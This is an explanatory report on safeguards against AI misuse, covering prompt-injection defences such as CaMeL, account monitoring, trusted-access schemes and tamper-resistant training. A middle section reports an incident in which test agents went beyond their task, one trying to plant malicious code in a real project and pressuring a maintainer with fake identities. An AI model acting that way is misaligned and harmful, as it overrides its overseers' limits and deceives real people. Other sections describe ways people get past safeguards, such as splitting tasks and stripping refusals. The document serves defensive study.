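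Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and use classifiers to detect them. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failure in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks and limiting what an injection could achieve.

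### Narrowing the permissions

Imagine that Ana runs a small shop and has an e-mail assistant that can read her messages, draft and send replies, and pay bills. She asks it to pay this month's invoice from her paper supplier and send the supplier a confirmation. One of her unread messages, from a fraudster, contains hidden instructions to pay a different account and forward Ana's customer list.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. If Ana only wants a summary of her inbox, the assistant doesn't need permission to send emails or make payments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise that an agent should never have more access than its user, and preferably less. For example, a booking assistant can look up free times in a calendar without reading the event descriptions, where someone could hide a prompt injection. Developers can also narrow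 the tools themselves, for instance by replacing the standard command for finding files on some computers, which can also run programs, with a tool that only searches.

An agent also needs credentials, such as a digital key that lets it act for Ana at the bank. A short-lived credential expires perhaps minutes after the agent receives it, and may cover only one kind of action. A thief therefore has little time to use it, but a hijacked agent can still misuse it while it is valid.

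With an allow-list, the operator names the permitted recipients, websites or commands, and the software blocks everything else. This is safer than listing what to block, because the operator doesn't have to anticipate every attack. But an incomplete or outdated list blocks legitimate work.

A sandbox limits the files and network connections available to the agent's programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing and running its own code. A sandbox can stop that code from damaging the company's live systems or contacting an outside server. It doesn't stop confidential data from appearing in the agent's answers and charts, since producing those is the agent's job. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, similarly point out that if the sandbox allows the agent to send e-mail, a prompt injection can still make it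 send sensitive data.

### Asking a person first

The software can also wait for a person's approval before a consequential action, such as making a payment, deleting something or sending a message to someone else. That person should see the actual recipient, amount and message, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary of them.

Approval works best when the decisions are few and easy to understand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking an e-mail is fairly easy on a desktop but much harder through a voice assistant. A user without technical training may not know whether a computer command is safe. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

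People also get tired, and if an assistant asks for permission all day, its user may start approving everything. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk to spare users many requests for approval. An agent could list calendar events after a basic automatic check, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted data, and need stronger approval to send an e-mail or transfer money. This depends on someone sorting the actions correctly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating messages within a company as safe, because an attacker could use an injected message to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

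### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. An injection in the order data can't affect the model, because the model never reads that data. However, the chatbot can't do anything its developers didn't put on the menu.

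Plan-then-execute is more flexible. The model lists all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the software then allows only those calls. If Ana asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague, the plan is to read the calendar and send one message to that colleague. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a payment or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the message.

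The map-reduce pattern suits large numbers of documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Another program or model then combines the answers. A malicious document can cause a false answer about itself, but it can't affect how the agent reads the others.

Willison proposed the dual large language model (LLM) pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text and stores what it finds under a label, such as "account number". The privileged model can then tell the software to use the stored value without seeing it.

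In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes its plan as a program, so the plan can include conditions and repeated steps, such as sending a message to everyone Ana met last week.

Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model doesn't see the instructions when it quotes a price.

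### How CaMeL tracks data

Separating the two models still leaves a serious gap. For Ana's request, the quarantined model has to find the supplier's account number in an e-mail. If a prompt injection makes it return the fraudster's number instead, the privileged model will carry out its plan correctly but pay the fraudster.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. As Willison explains, the privileged model converts the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Ana's request, the program would:

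1. find the latest invoice from the paper supplier
2. have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number
3. pay that amount to that account
4. send the supplier a confirmation.

CaMeL runs this program with a custom interpreter, software that carries out the steps one at a time. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record its source and who may see it. The account number came from an e-mail, so it is tagged as untrusted, as is anything calculated from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. Ana's policy might allow payments to accounts she has saved and require her approval for any other. The fraudster's account isn't one she has saved, so the interpreter stops the payment without having to recognise the injection.

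This design can also improve privacy. Extracting an account number is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model on Ana's own computer could do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see her request but not her e-mails.

*PACE* (2026) describes FIDES and RTBAS, which use similar ideas. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and plans one action at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance. RTBAS asks the user when its automatic checks can't determine whether a tool call is safe.

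The table applies the main controls to Ana's assistant, taking each one separately.

| Control | What the fraudster's e-mail could still cause | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Permission only to read and draft | A misleading summary or draft | She sends every message and makes every payment herself |
| Short-lived credential | A wrong payment before the credential expires | She authorises the assistant more often |
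| Allow-list of payees and recipients | A wrong amount to a real supplier, or a misleading message to a listed contact | She has to add each new supplier |
| Sandbox | Harm through the permitted e-mail and payment connections | Some attachments or links may not work |
| Approval of every message and payment | Anything she approves without checking | Frequent interruptions |
| Plan fixed in advance | A wrong account, amount or message within the planned steps | The assistant can't add a step when an e-mail calls for one |
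| Separate planning and reading models | False details passed from the reading model to a tool | Slower answers and more computing |
| CaMeL with a policy on payees | A wrong amount, unless the policy limits amounts too | She or the developer has to write and update policies, and the system blocks some legitimate tasks |

Fixing the plan in advance limits an e-mail assistant less than one might expect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. The exception is a request such as "do what this e-mail asks", where the untrusted text contains the task.

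### How many tasks agents can still complete

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks under a strict policy that rejects any tool call involving untrusted data. They attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

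The loss can be much larger on some kinds of task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives results for 21 AgentDojo tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service. TypeGuard, another system that tracks data, solved 15 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL solved 7 under the same conditions. The loss may be larger on chat tasks because they often involve passing content from one person's message to someone else, which the policies restrict. In real use, the software could ask the user about some of these blocked actions, so some tasks would be interrupted instead of failing.

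Some defences reduce task completion less. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a system that uses changing rules and isolates injected instructions. The table shows the percentage of users' tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo.

| Model | No attack, unprotected | No attack, with DRIFT | Under attack, unprotected | Under attack, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.6% | 57.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
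| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 71.6% | 55.4% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.3% | 73.4% | 52.8% | 64.2% |

When there was no attack, DRIFT reduced the task completion rate by 5 or 6 percentage points for three of the four models. Under attack, it helped three of the four complete more tasks, because an injection also diverts an unprotected agent from its user's request. These models are old, and completing the user's task doesn't show that an agent resisted the injection, since it could complete the task and also follow the injected instructions.

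CaMeL has other drawbacks. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that this could delay a task that involves reading ten e-mails by more than ten seconds at the speeds of earlier models. Every tool also needs a policy, so a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated or contradictory rules.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so it protects Ana from the fraudster but does much less to stop Ana from committing fraud herself, especially if she sets the policies. To guard against a malicious user, the operator has to set limits the user can't change. Even an honest user might paste in hostile text without noticing. Tallam and Miller add that information can leak indirectly, for example through how long a task takes.

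### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. An e-mail tool has a clear purpose and a named recipient, but a click can delete a file or open a link, depending on what is on the screen. The agent also seems to need to see the screen before choosing its next action, which conflicts with planning before reading.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a model can plan for much of what might appear on the screen. Their privileged model writes a program with many branches, such as one for a page with a cookie notice and one for a page without. A quarantined model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo plans. The agent leaves roughly half of each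 plan unused.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser and an office suite, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance when used with the system. Some smaller models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helps them more.

The fixed program stops an injection from adding new actions, but a deceptive page can still make the quarantined model return false information, which leads the agent to take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using an independent model as a second check. They expect any such check to be fallible. CaMeL's usual policies don't help much here, because a rule about clicks doesn't account for what a particular click will do.

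### Harm from permitted steps

Permissions that look narrow can still be too broad in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for and move files. A prompt injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. Similarly, an agent that can't contact a dangerous website could write code that contacts the site when its user runs it.

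A malicious user can misuse an agent by combining steps that are each permitted. Looking up a company's staff, drafting a message and sending it are all ordinary office tasks, but together they could be used to commit fraud. An operator can limit the number of messages an agent sends or the total value of its payments, and can forbid particular combinations, such as sending anything outside the company after reading confidential files. These rules will also stop some honest work. For example, a salesperson may need to read a confidential price list before writing to a customer.

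Operators may also grant broad permissions on purpose because the task seems to need them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in July 2026.

### AISI's agent incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI did 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet to download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

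Agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

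The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and only human vigilance stopped them.

This was a malfunction, since nobody had asked the agents to attack real people, but a malicious user or a prompt injection could have exploited the same internet access. AISI had given the agents that access, and they used it without breaking out of their sandbox.

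Several things contributed to the incident. The task was hard, and in some runs mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the test. In other runs, agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people or misuse the internet.

An explicit prohibition might have helped, but further tests suggest it wouldn't have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but the problem was more prominent in Mythos 5.

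The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and promised three changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made the changes and could resume most testing. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been standard in these tests, and finer network controls limit what the agent can reach. These limits may make the tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet, so AISI is trying to keep them as realistic as it safely can.

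AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. When designing tests, it now assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task and checks that the intended solution works. AISI (2026) wrote later in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

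## Checking users and acting on accounts

The provider of a hosted model can also check who its users are, record what each account does and close accounts that break its rules. The checks and records give it information that a classifier can't get from a single exchange, such as who sent a request and what else they asked for that week.

### From sign-up to referral

Suppose the criminals who pose as a bank open an account with a chat service. On Monday they ask for a friendly letter about a new security check. On Tuesday they ask for replies to nervous customers, and on Wednesday they ask for the letter in six languages. A real bank's staff could send any of these requests, so there is no good reason for a classifier to block them.

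The provider's first chance to stop the group is at sign-up. It can compare a new customer's phone number or payment card with those of closed accounts to spot someone it has already banned. It can also ask for identity documents. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks users for government-issued ID and makes no exceptions. Such checks also reject honest people. When an organisation applies for verification, OpenAI may reject an ID because it is expired, blurry or damaged. Nobody can manually override the result, but the applicant keeps any access it already had.

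Usage limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. They would slow the criminals down even if every message looked innocent. They also make it harder to get past other controls by trying repeatedly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1 in 200 chance, 300 variations have a 78% chance of at least one success, while ten have a 5% chance. A low limit would also obstruct a real bank that writes to thousands of customers, so a provider needs a way to raise it for customers it knows.

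A provider has to log requests to find patterns across them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

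Automated systems can then review many conversations together. The letter, the replies and the translations look much more like fraud as a set than separately, especially if the account doesn't belong to a bank.

Repeated flags are also better evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless requests, and an honest customer sends 1,000 requests a month. About 39% of these customers will get at least one flag in a month, but only about one in 6,000 will get five or more. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, someone who sends 20 of them will get about 19 flags. This calculation assumes that false flags are spread evenly, but in practice they cluster on subjects such as biology. An honest biologist could collect five quickly, so someone still has to look at what the flags were about.

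If the evidence is weak, the provider can start with a warning or a temporary restriction. OpenAI sometimes blocks or slows a request that looks like cyber abuse, or sends it to a fallback model, and tells the user that it has limited their access. An honest user learns from a warning what isn't allowed. The provider can also learn from the user's reaction, because someone who immediately rewords the request ten times looks more suspicious than someone who drops it.

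With stronger evidence, the provider suspends the account. Investigators also look for other accounts run by the same people, since closing one account out of ten would barely interrupt them. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans was higher. Nobody knows how many accounts the company missed, so the number of bans doesn't show what share of misuse it caught.

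Finally, the provider can share what it knows with the authorities or other companies. OpenAI did both after banning accounts that belonged to a scam network, which had used AI-generated images to advertise jobs in Cambodia and may have contacted hundreds of targets. The law sometimes requires a report, as it does when OpenAI finds apparent child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds another step, using each investigation to improve the provider's own classifiers and policies.

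### Two operations found through their accounts

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two linked units that it associates with Iranian security agencies. The units were building tools to identify and monitor Iranians. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it carried out many of the requests for software, much of which could look like ordinary programming work. The investigators found that the two units worked differently but fed information into the same central system. This would have been very hard to tell from any one request.

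The other investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so a provider that relied only on classifiers might not have investigated further. Anthropic did because the work was planned for a military research institute. It found that the request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The company banned the associated accounts and informed governments and other AI developers. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

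The ban didn't last. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new accounts under fresh identities.

### Trusted access for security professionals

Providers can also use identity checks to give people more access. Under a trusted access scheme, a provider relaxes some controls for certain users it has verified. These schemes are most developed in cybersecurity, where professionals often need the same help as attackers. For example, a company may hire a penetration tester to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The tester may need to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

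Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two, called Blue and Red. The table shows both schemes as of about the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business check, description of security work, basic account security | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
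| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also professional credentials or past work, background checks and stricter security | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, and a review with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
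| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Identity or organisation check and intended use | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Advanced security assessments and research on flaws |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. A company supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify with at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The registration requirement means a newly founded small firm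 would have to wait.

Some controls remain after approval. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay in place. It warns approved users that they may get some refusals for permitted work. They also need separate approval before using the relaxed controls to serve their own customers. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the extra access until the number comes down.

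At OpenAI, the access a tier gives depends on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only for Red users on its newer GPT-6.2 models. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, and can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. In OpenAI's coding app, the relaxed setting is off until the user turns it on for a request. This default is sensible because an approved engineer doesn't need the relaxed setting for most of the day.

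Verified accounts are attractive to thieves, so both companies require extra security. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with at least one physical security key, a device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Those who stop meeting the requirements can lose access. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop letting Defense Access users connect their software with long-lived digital keys.

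Logging is also a condition. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's approval doesn't include an exemption, so customers have to arrange one separately.

Credentials don't guarantee good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two of the companies they were extorting. OpenAI accepts that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that, together with its other safeguards, they reduce the risk enough for it to offer riskier capabilities to more defenders.

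### Defenders who are blocked or delayed

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product they were responsible for. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. They switched to an open-weight model, which confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the result.

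Some of these objections have partial answers. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven business days for a decision. The target for Defense Access is now two days, but Red Team applications are taking longer than their two-week target because demand is high. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for the strongest models can keep it for internal work.

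Anthropic also says that nobody needs the programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code and fixing known problems. But the engineer's case shows how easily such a task can lead to work that the classifiers may block. To know whether a flaw matters, for example, a developer may have to show that someone could exploit it.

The engineer's strongest argument is that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. The block probably did little to hinder attackers in this case, since an open-weight model could handle such a simple flaw. Blocking may matter more for harder attacks. AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on the newest hosted models can therefore give defenders a few months' advantage, but only if defenders can get access quickly.

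Anthropic's October guidance also lists reasons for turning organisations away: doubts about who an applicant is, work outside the programme's defensive purpose, and the risk that someone could pass on the capabilities or force the organisation to share them. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but some depend on where an organisation operates, which an honest security team may be unable to change.

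Providers also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue users. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

### Monitoring customers who want no records

Many businesses have had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the answers. A law firm may need this to protect its clients' secrets, and a bank may have to follow strict rules about who can see its records. But these contracts remove most of the evidence needed for a review across conversations. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results under such contracts, so it can count flags, but it can't tell from a count what the flagged requests have in common.

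When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it included these customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. The company consulted more than 100 customers and designed an alternative in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

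This should work well if the misuser is a thief or a dishonest employee. It offers less protection if the misuser is the customer, who would then receive the warning. The system was still not generally available in early December, and Anthropic has meanwhile allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, but it can act against the account on that basis, so a dishonest customer can't simply ignore the warning. When OpenAI announced the system in August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

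However, OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether the warning was a false positive, so an honest customer may have to share private material to show it did nothing wrong. OpenAI now requires the system for any project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

Customers lose some privacy even if no person reads what they write, because a program still examines all of it. A journalist or a lawyer may be less frank as a result. Storing the records with the customer reduces the risk that the provider leaks them, but the customer then has to protect them.

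### Split tasks, borrowed accounts and other providers

People can hide a harmful project by dividing it into parts that look innocent. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who was building software to steal passwords and spy on people. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks spread over several sessions.

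Review across conversations is the main defence against this, but it has to distinguish the project from honest work made of similar parts, such as fraud training for a company's staff. Keeping records for longer would reveal more context but further reduce users' privacy.

The parts may also be spread over many accounts, and an account doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic found an account used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer asked for help with research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and that request was mixed in with the other customers' messages. The volume of messages was a clue that a reviewer couldn't have found in any single exchange, but a reviewer who assumed the account had one user would have misunderstood the activity.

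Identity checks don't catch stolen credentials, because the account itself passes them. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals took a digital key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The provider then has to separate the thief's activity from the owner's, because closing the account would also cut off the victim.

Someone who loses access to one provider can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people misusing AI may use different models at different stages of an operation. After the ban, the developer of the platform for life scientists changed the software to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would probably refuse. No single company could then see the whole project, which is why Anthropic shares its findings with competitors.

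Forcing a misuser to switch models can still reduce the harm if the alternative is less capable. Anthropic's classifiers limited one researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, to the company's weakest models. The company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. As weaker models improve, this benefit will shrink unless their safeguards improve too.

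A ban can also come too late. One customer used Claude to develop a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the design. But the finished system ran on the operator's own computers with local models, so the ban had no effect on it.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Checking users protects a specialised biology model only if people can't easily make their own. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying or building such tools. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published a test of whether agents can rebuild biology tools from published descriptions.

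In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to recreate selected functions of three tools. Two are public. The third, which designs molecules, is closed-source; its developer has published a paper about it but not the code or weights. The agents had 12 hours and one specialised chip in a sandbox without internet access. They received training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. A separate system then compared each result with the original tool, using tests that the agents couldn't see.

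The agents had considerable success rebuilding the selected functions of the two simpler tools. All four agents roughly matched the closed-source tool on the main measure, and the best agent's version of one of the public tools outperformed the original. None clearly reproduced the most complex tool. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

This is a warning for access schemes that rely on keeping a tool's code and weights private, but the evidence is limited. The closed-source tool was the simplest of the three, and scores on its main measure were nearly perfect, so good copies were hard to tell from excellent ones. A copy that scores high on one function also isn't necessarily equal to the whole tool. The agents may have remembered parts of the public tools from their training, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this.

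The agents also received the right training data, which someone trying to rebuild a restricted tool might not have. For the closed-source tool, they did about as well with the abstract as with the full paper. Publishing fewer details might therefore do little to protect a simple tool, and controlling access to sensitive data could matter more.

Safeguards on the coding agents could also help. The team tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. However, some of the agents that took part were open-weight models, and a provider's identity checks and bans wouldn't stop someone from running those privately.

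## Controls on models anyone can download

Identity checks, usage limits and bans only work while a provider runs the model, so they offer no protection once its weights are public.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained it to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Of these safeguards, normally only the trained refusals come with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them.

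GLM-5.3's refusals may have been weak to begin with. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but government testers had similar experiences with other Chinese open-weight models. NIST reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in British and American tests. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

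The developer also can't undo a bad release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with the open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger version had over 3 million downloads a month.

Once anyone can download a model, its developers can influence how it is used mostly through what they did before release. They can filter the training data, though someone with the right data can easily undo this. They can also try to make the model's refusals harder to remove.

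### Training against later modification

Tamper-resistant training rewards a model for still refusing harmful requests after someone else has changed it, whereas ordinary refusal training only rewards refusals from the model in its current form. The developer has no control over changes made after the model is downloaded, so it simulates them during training.

In each round, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model and modifies it as a misuser might. It measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost, then adjusts the original model's weights so that the same modification would do less damage. In simplified form, the program minimises

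L(w) = L_useful(w) + λ × average of L_safeguard(T(w))

where w stands for the model's weights and T(w) for the weights after a simulated modification T. L_useful is high if the model does badly on ordinary tasks. L_safeguard is high if the modified copy gives harmful answers, and the program averages it over the modifications it has simulated. As in fail-closed training, λ sets how much the second term counts. Because the formula measures the safeguard on the modified copy, a model that refuses perfectly still gets a bad score if a small change would make it stop.

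A related approach, self-degraded defence, is meant to make a model lose its general abilities when someone removes its refusals. That person could still get the model to cooperate, but its answers would be of little use.

Simulation takes a lot of computing because every adjustment to the original model requires a small training run on a copy. The developer can therefore simulate only fairly short modifications, whereas a misuser can keep going for longer. Casper and colleagues add that each existing method trains against a narrow class of modifications, and they suggest training against a wider variety. They also describe attempts to train false information about dangerous procedures into models, so that any instructions they give are wrong. So far, this false information doesn't carry over reliably to differently worded questions, and it can disrupt the model's knowledge of other subjects.

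### What TamperBench found

Developers have mostly tested these defences in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same set of tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences.

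The team applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Some imitated someone trying to misuse the model, while others imitated a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. For each combination of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that led to the most harmful answers.

The program could choose only settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 10% or less. The limit was relative, so a model that originally scored 50% had to keep at least 45%. Without this limit, the results would have overstated the danger, because a badly degraded model may comply with harmful requests but lack the knowledge to give useful answers. When the team dropped the limit, one model with 8 billion parameters became very likely to answer harmful requests, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%.

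The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer between 0 and 1. A refusal gets 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. Many partly useful answers could produce an average of 0.74, so that figure doesn't mean that 74% of the requests succeeded. The grader also doesn't check whether instructions would work in practice, so a confident but mistaken answer can score high.

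All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Not all of this was due to tampering, because one Mistral model scored 0.64 before anyone changed it.

The defences helped very little. One reduced the Llama model's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.87. Another, TAR, which simulates tampering during training, reduced it by 0.12. But the model defended with TAR scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

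Hossain's team then applied seven defences to each of three models, producing 21 more models to test. None withstood the full set of tampering methods while staying useful. The team also tried much weaker tampering and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. One of these, Booster, then reduced the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, scores stayed at 0.82 or above for both defences on all three models. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but it would hardly delay someone persistent who wanted to misuse the model.

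Most of these models are very small by the standards of late 2026. The team ran a few preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help. The benchmark also measures only refusals, so a model that never learned a dangerous subject could fail by answering, even if its answers would be of little use.

### Why developers' own results look better

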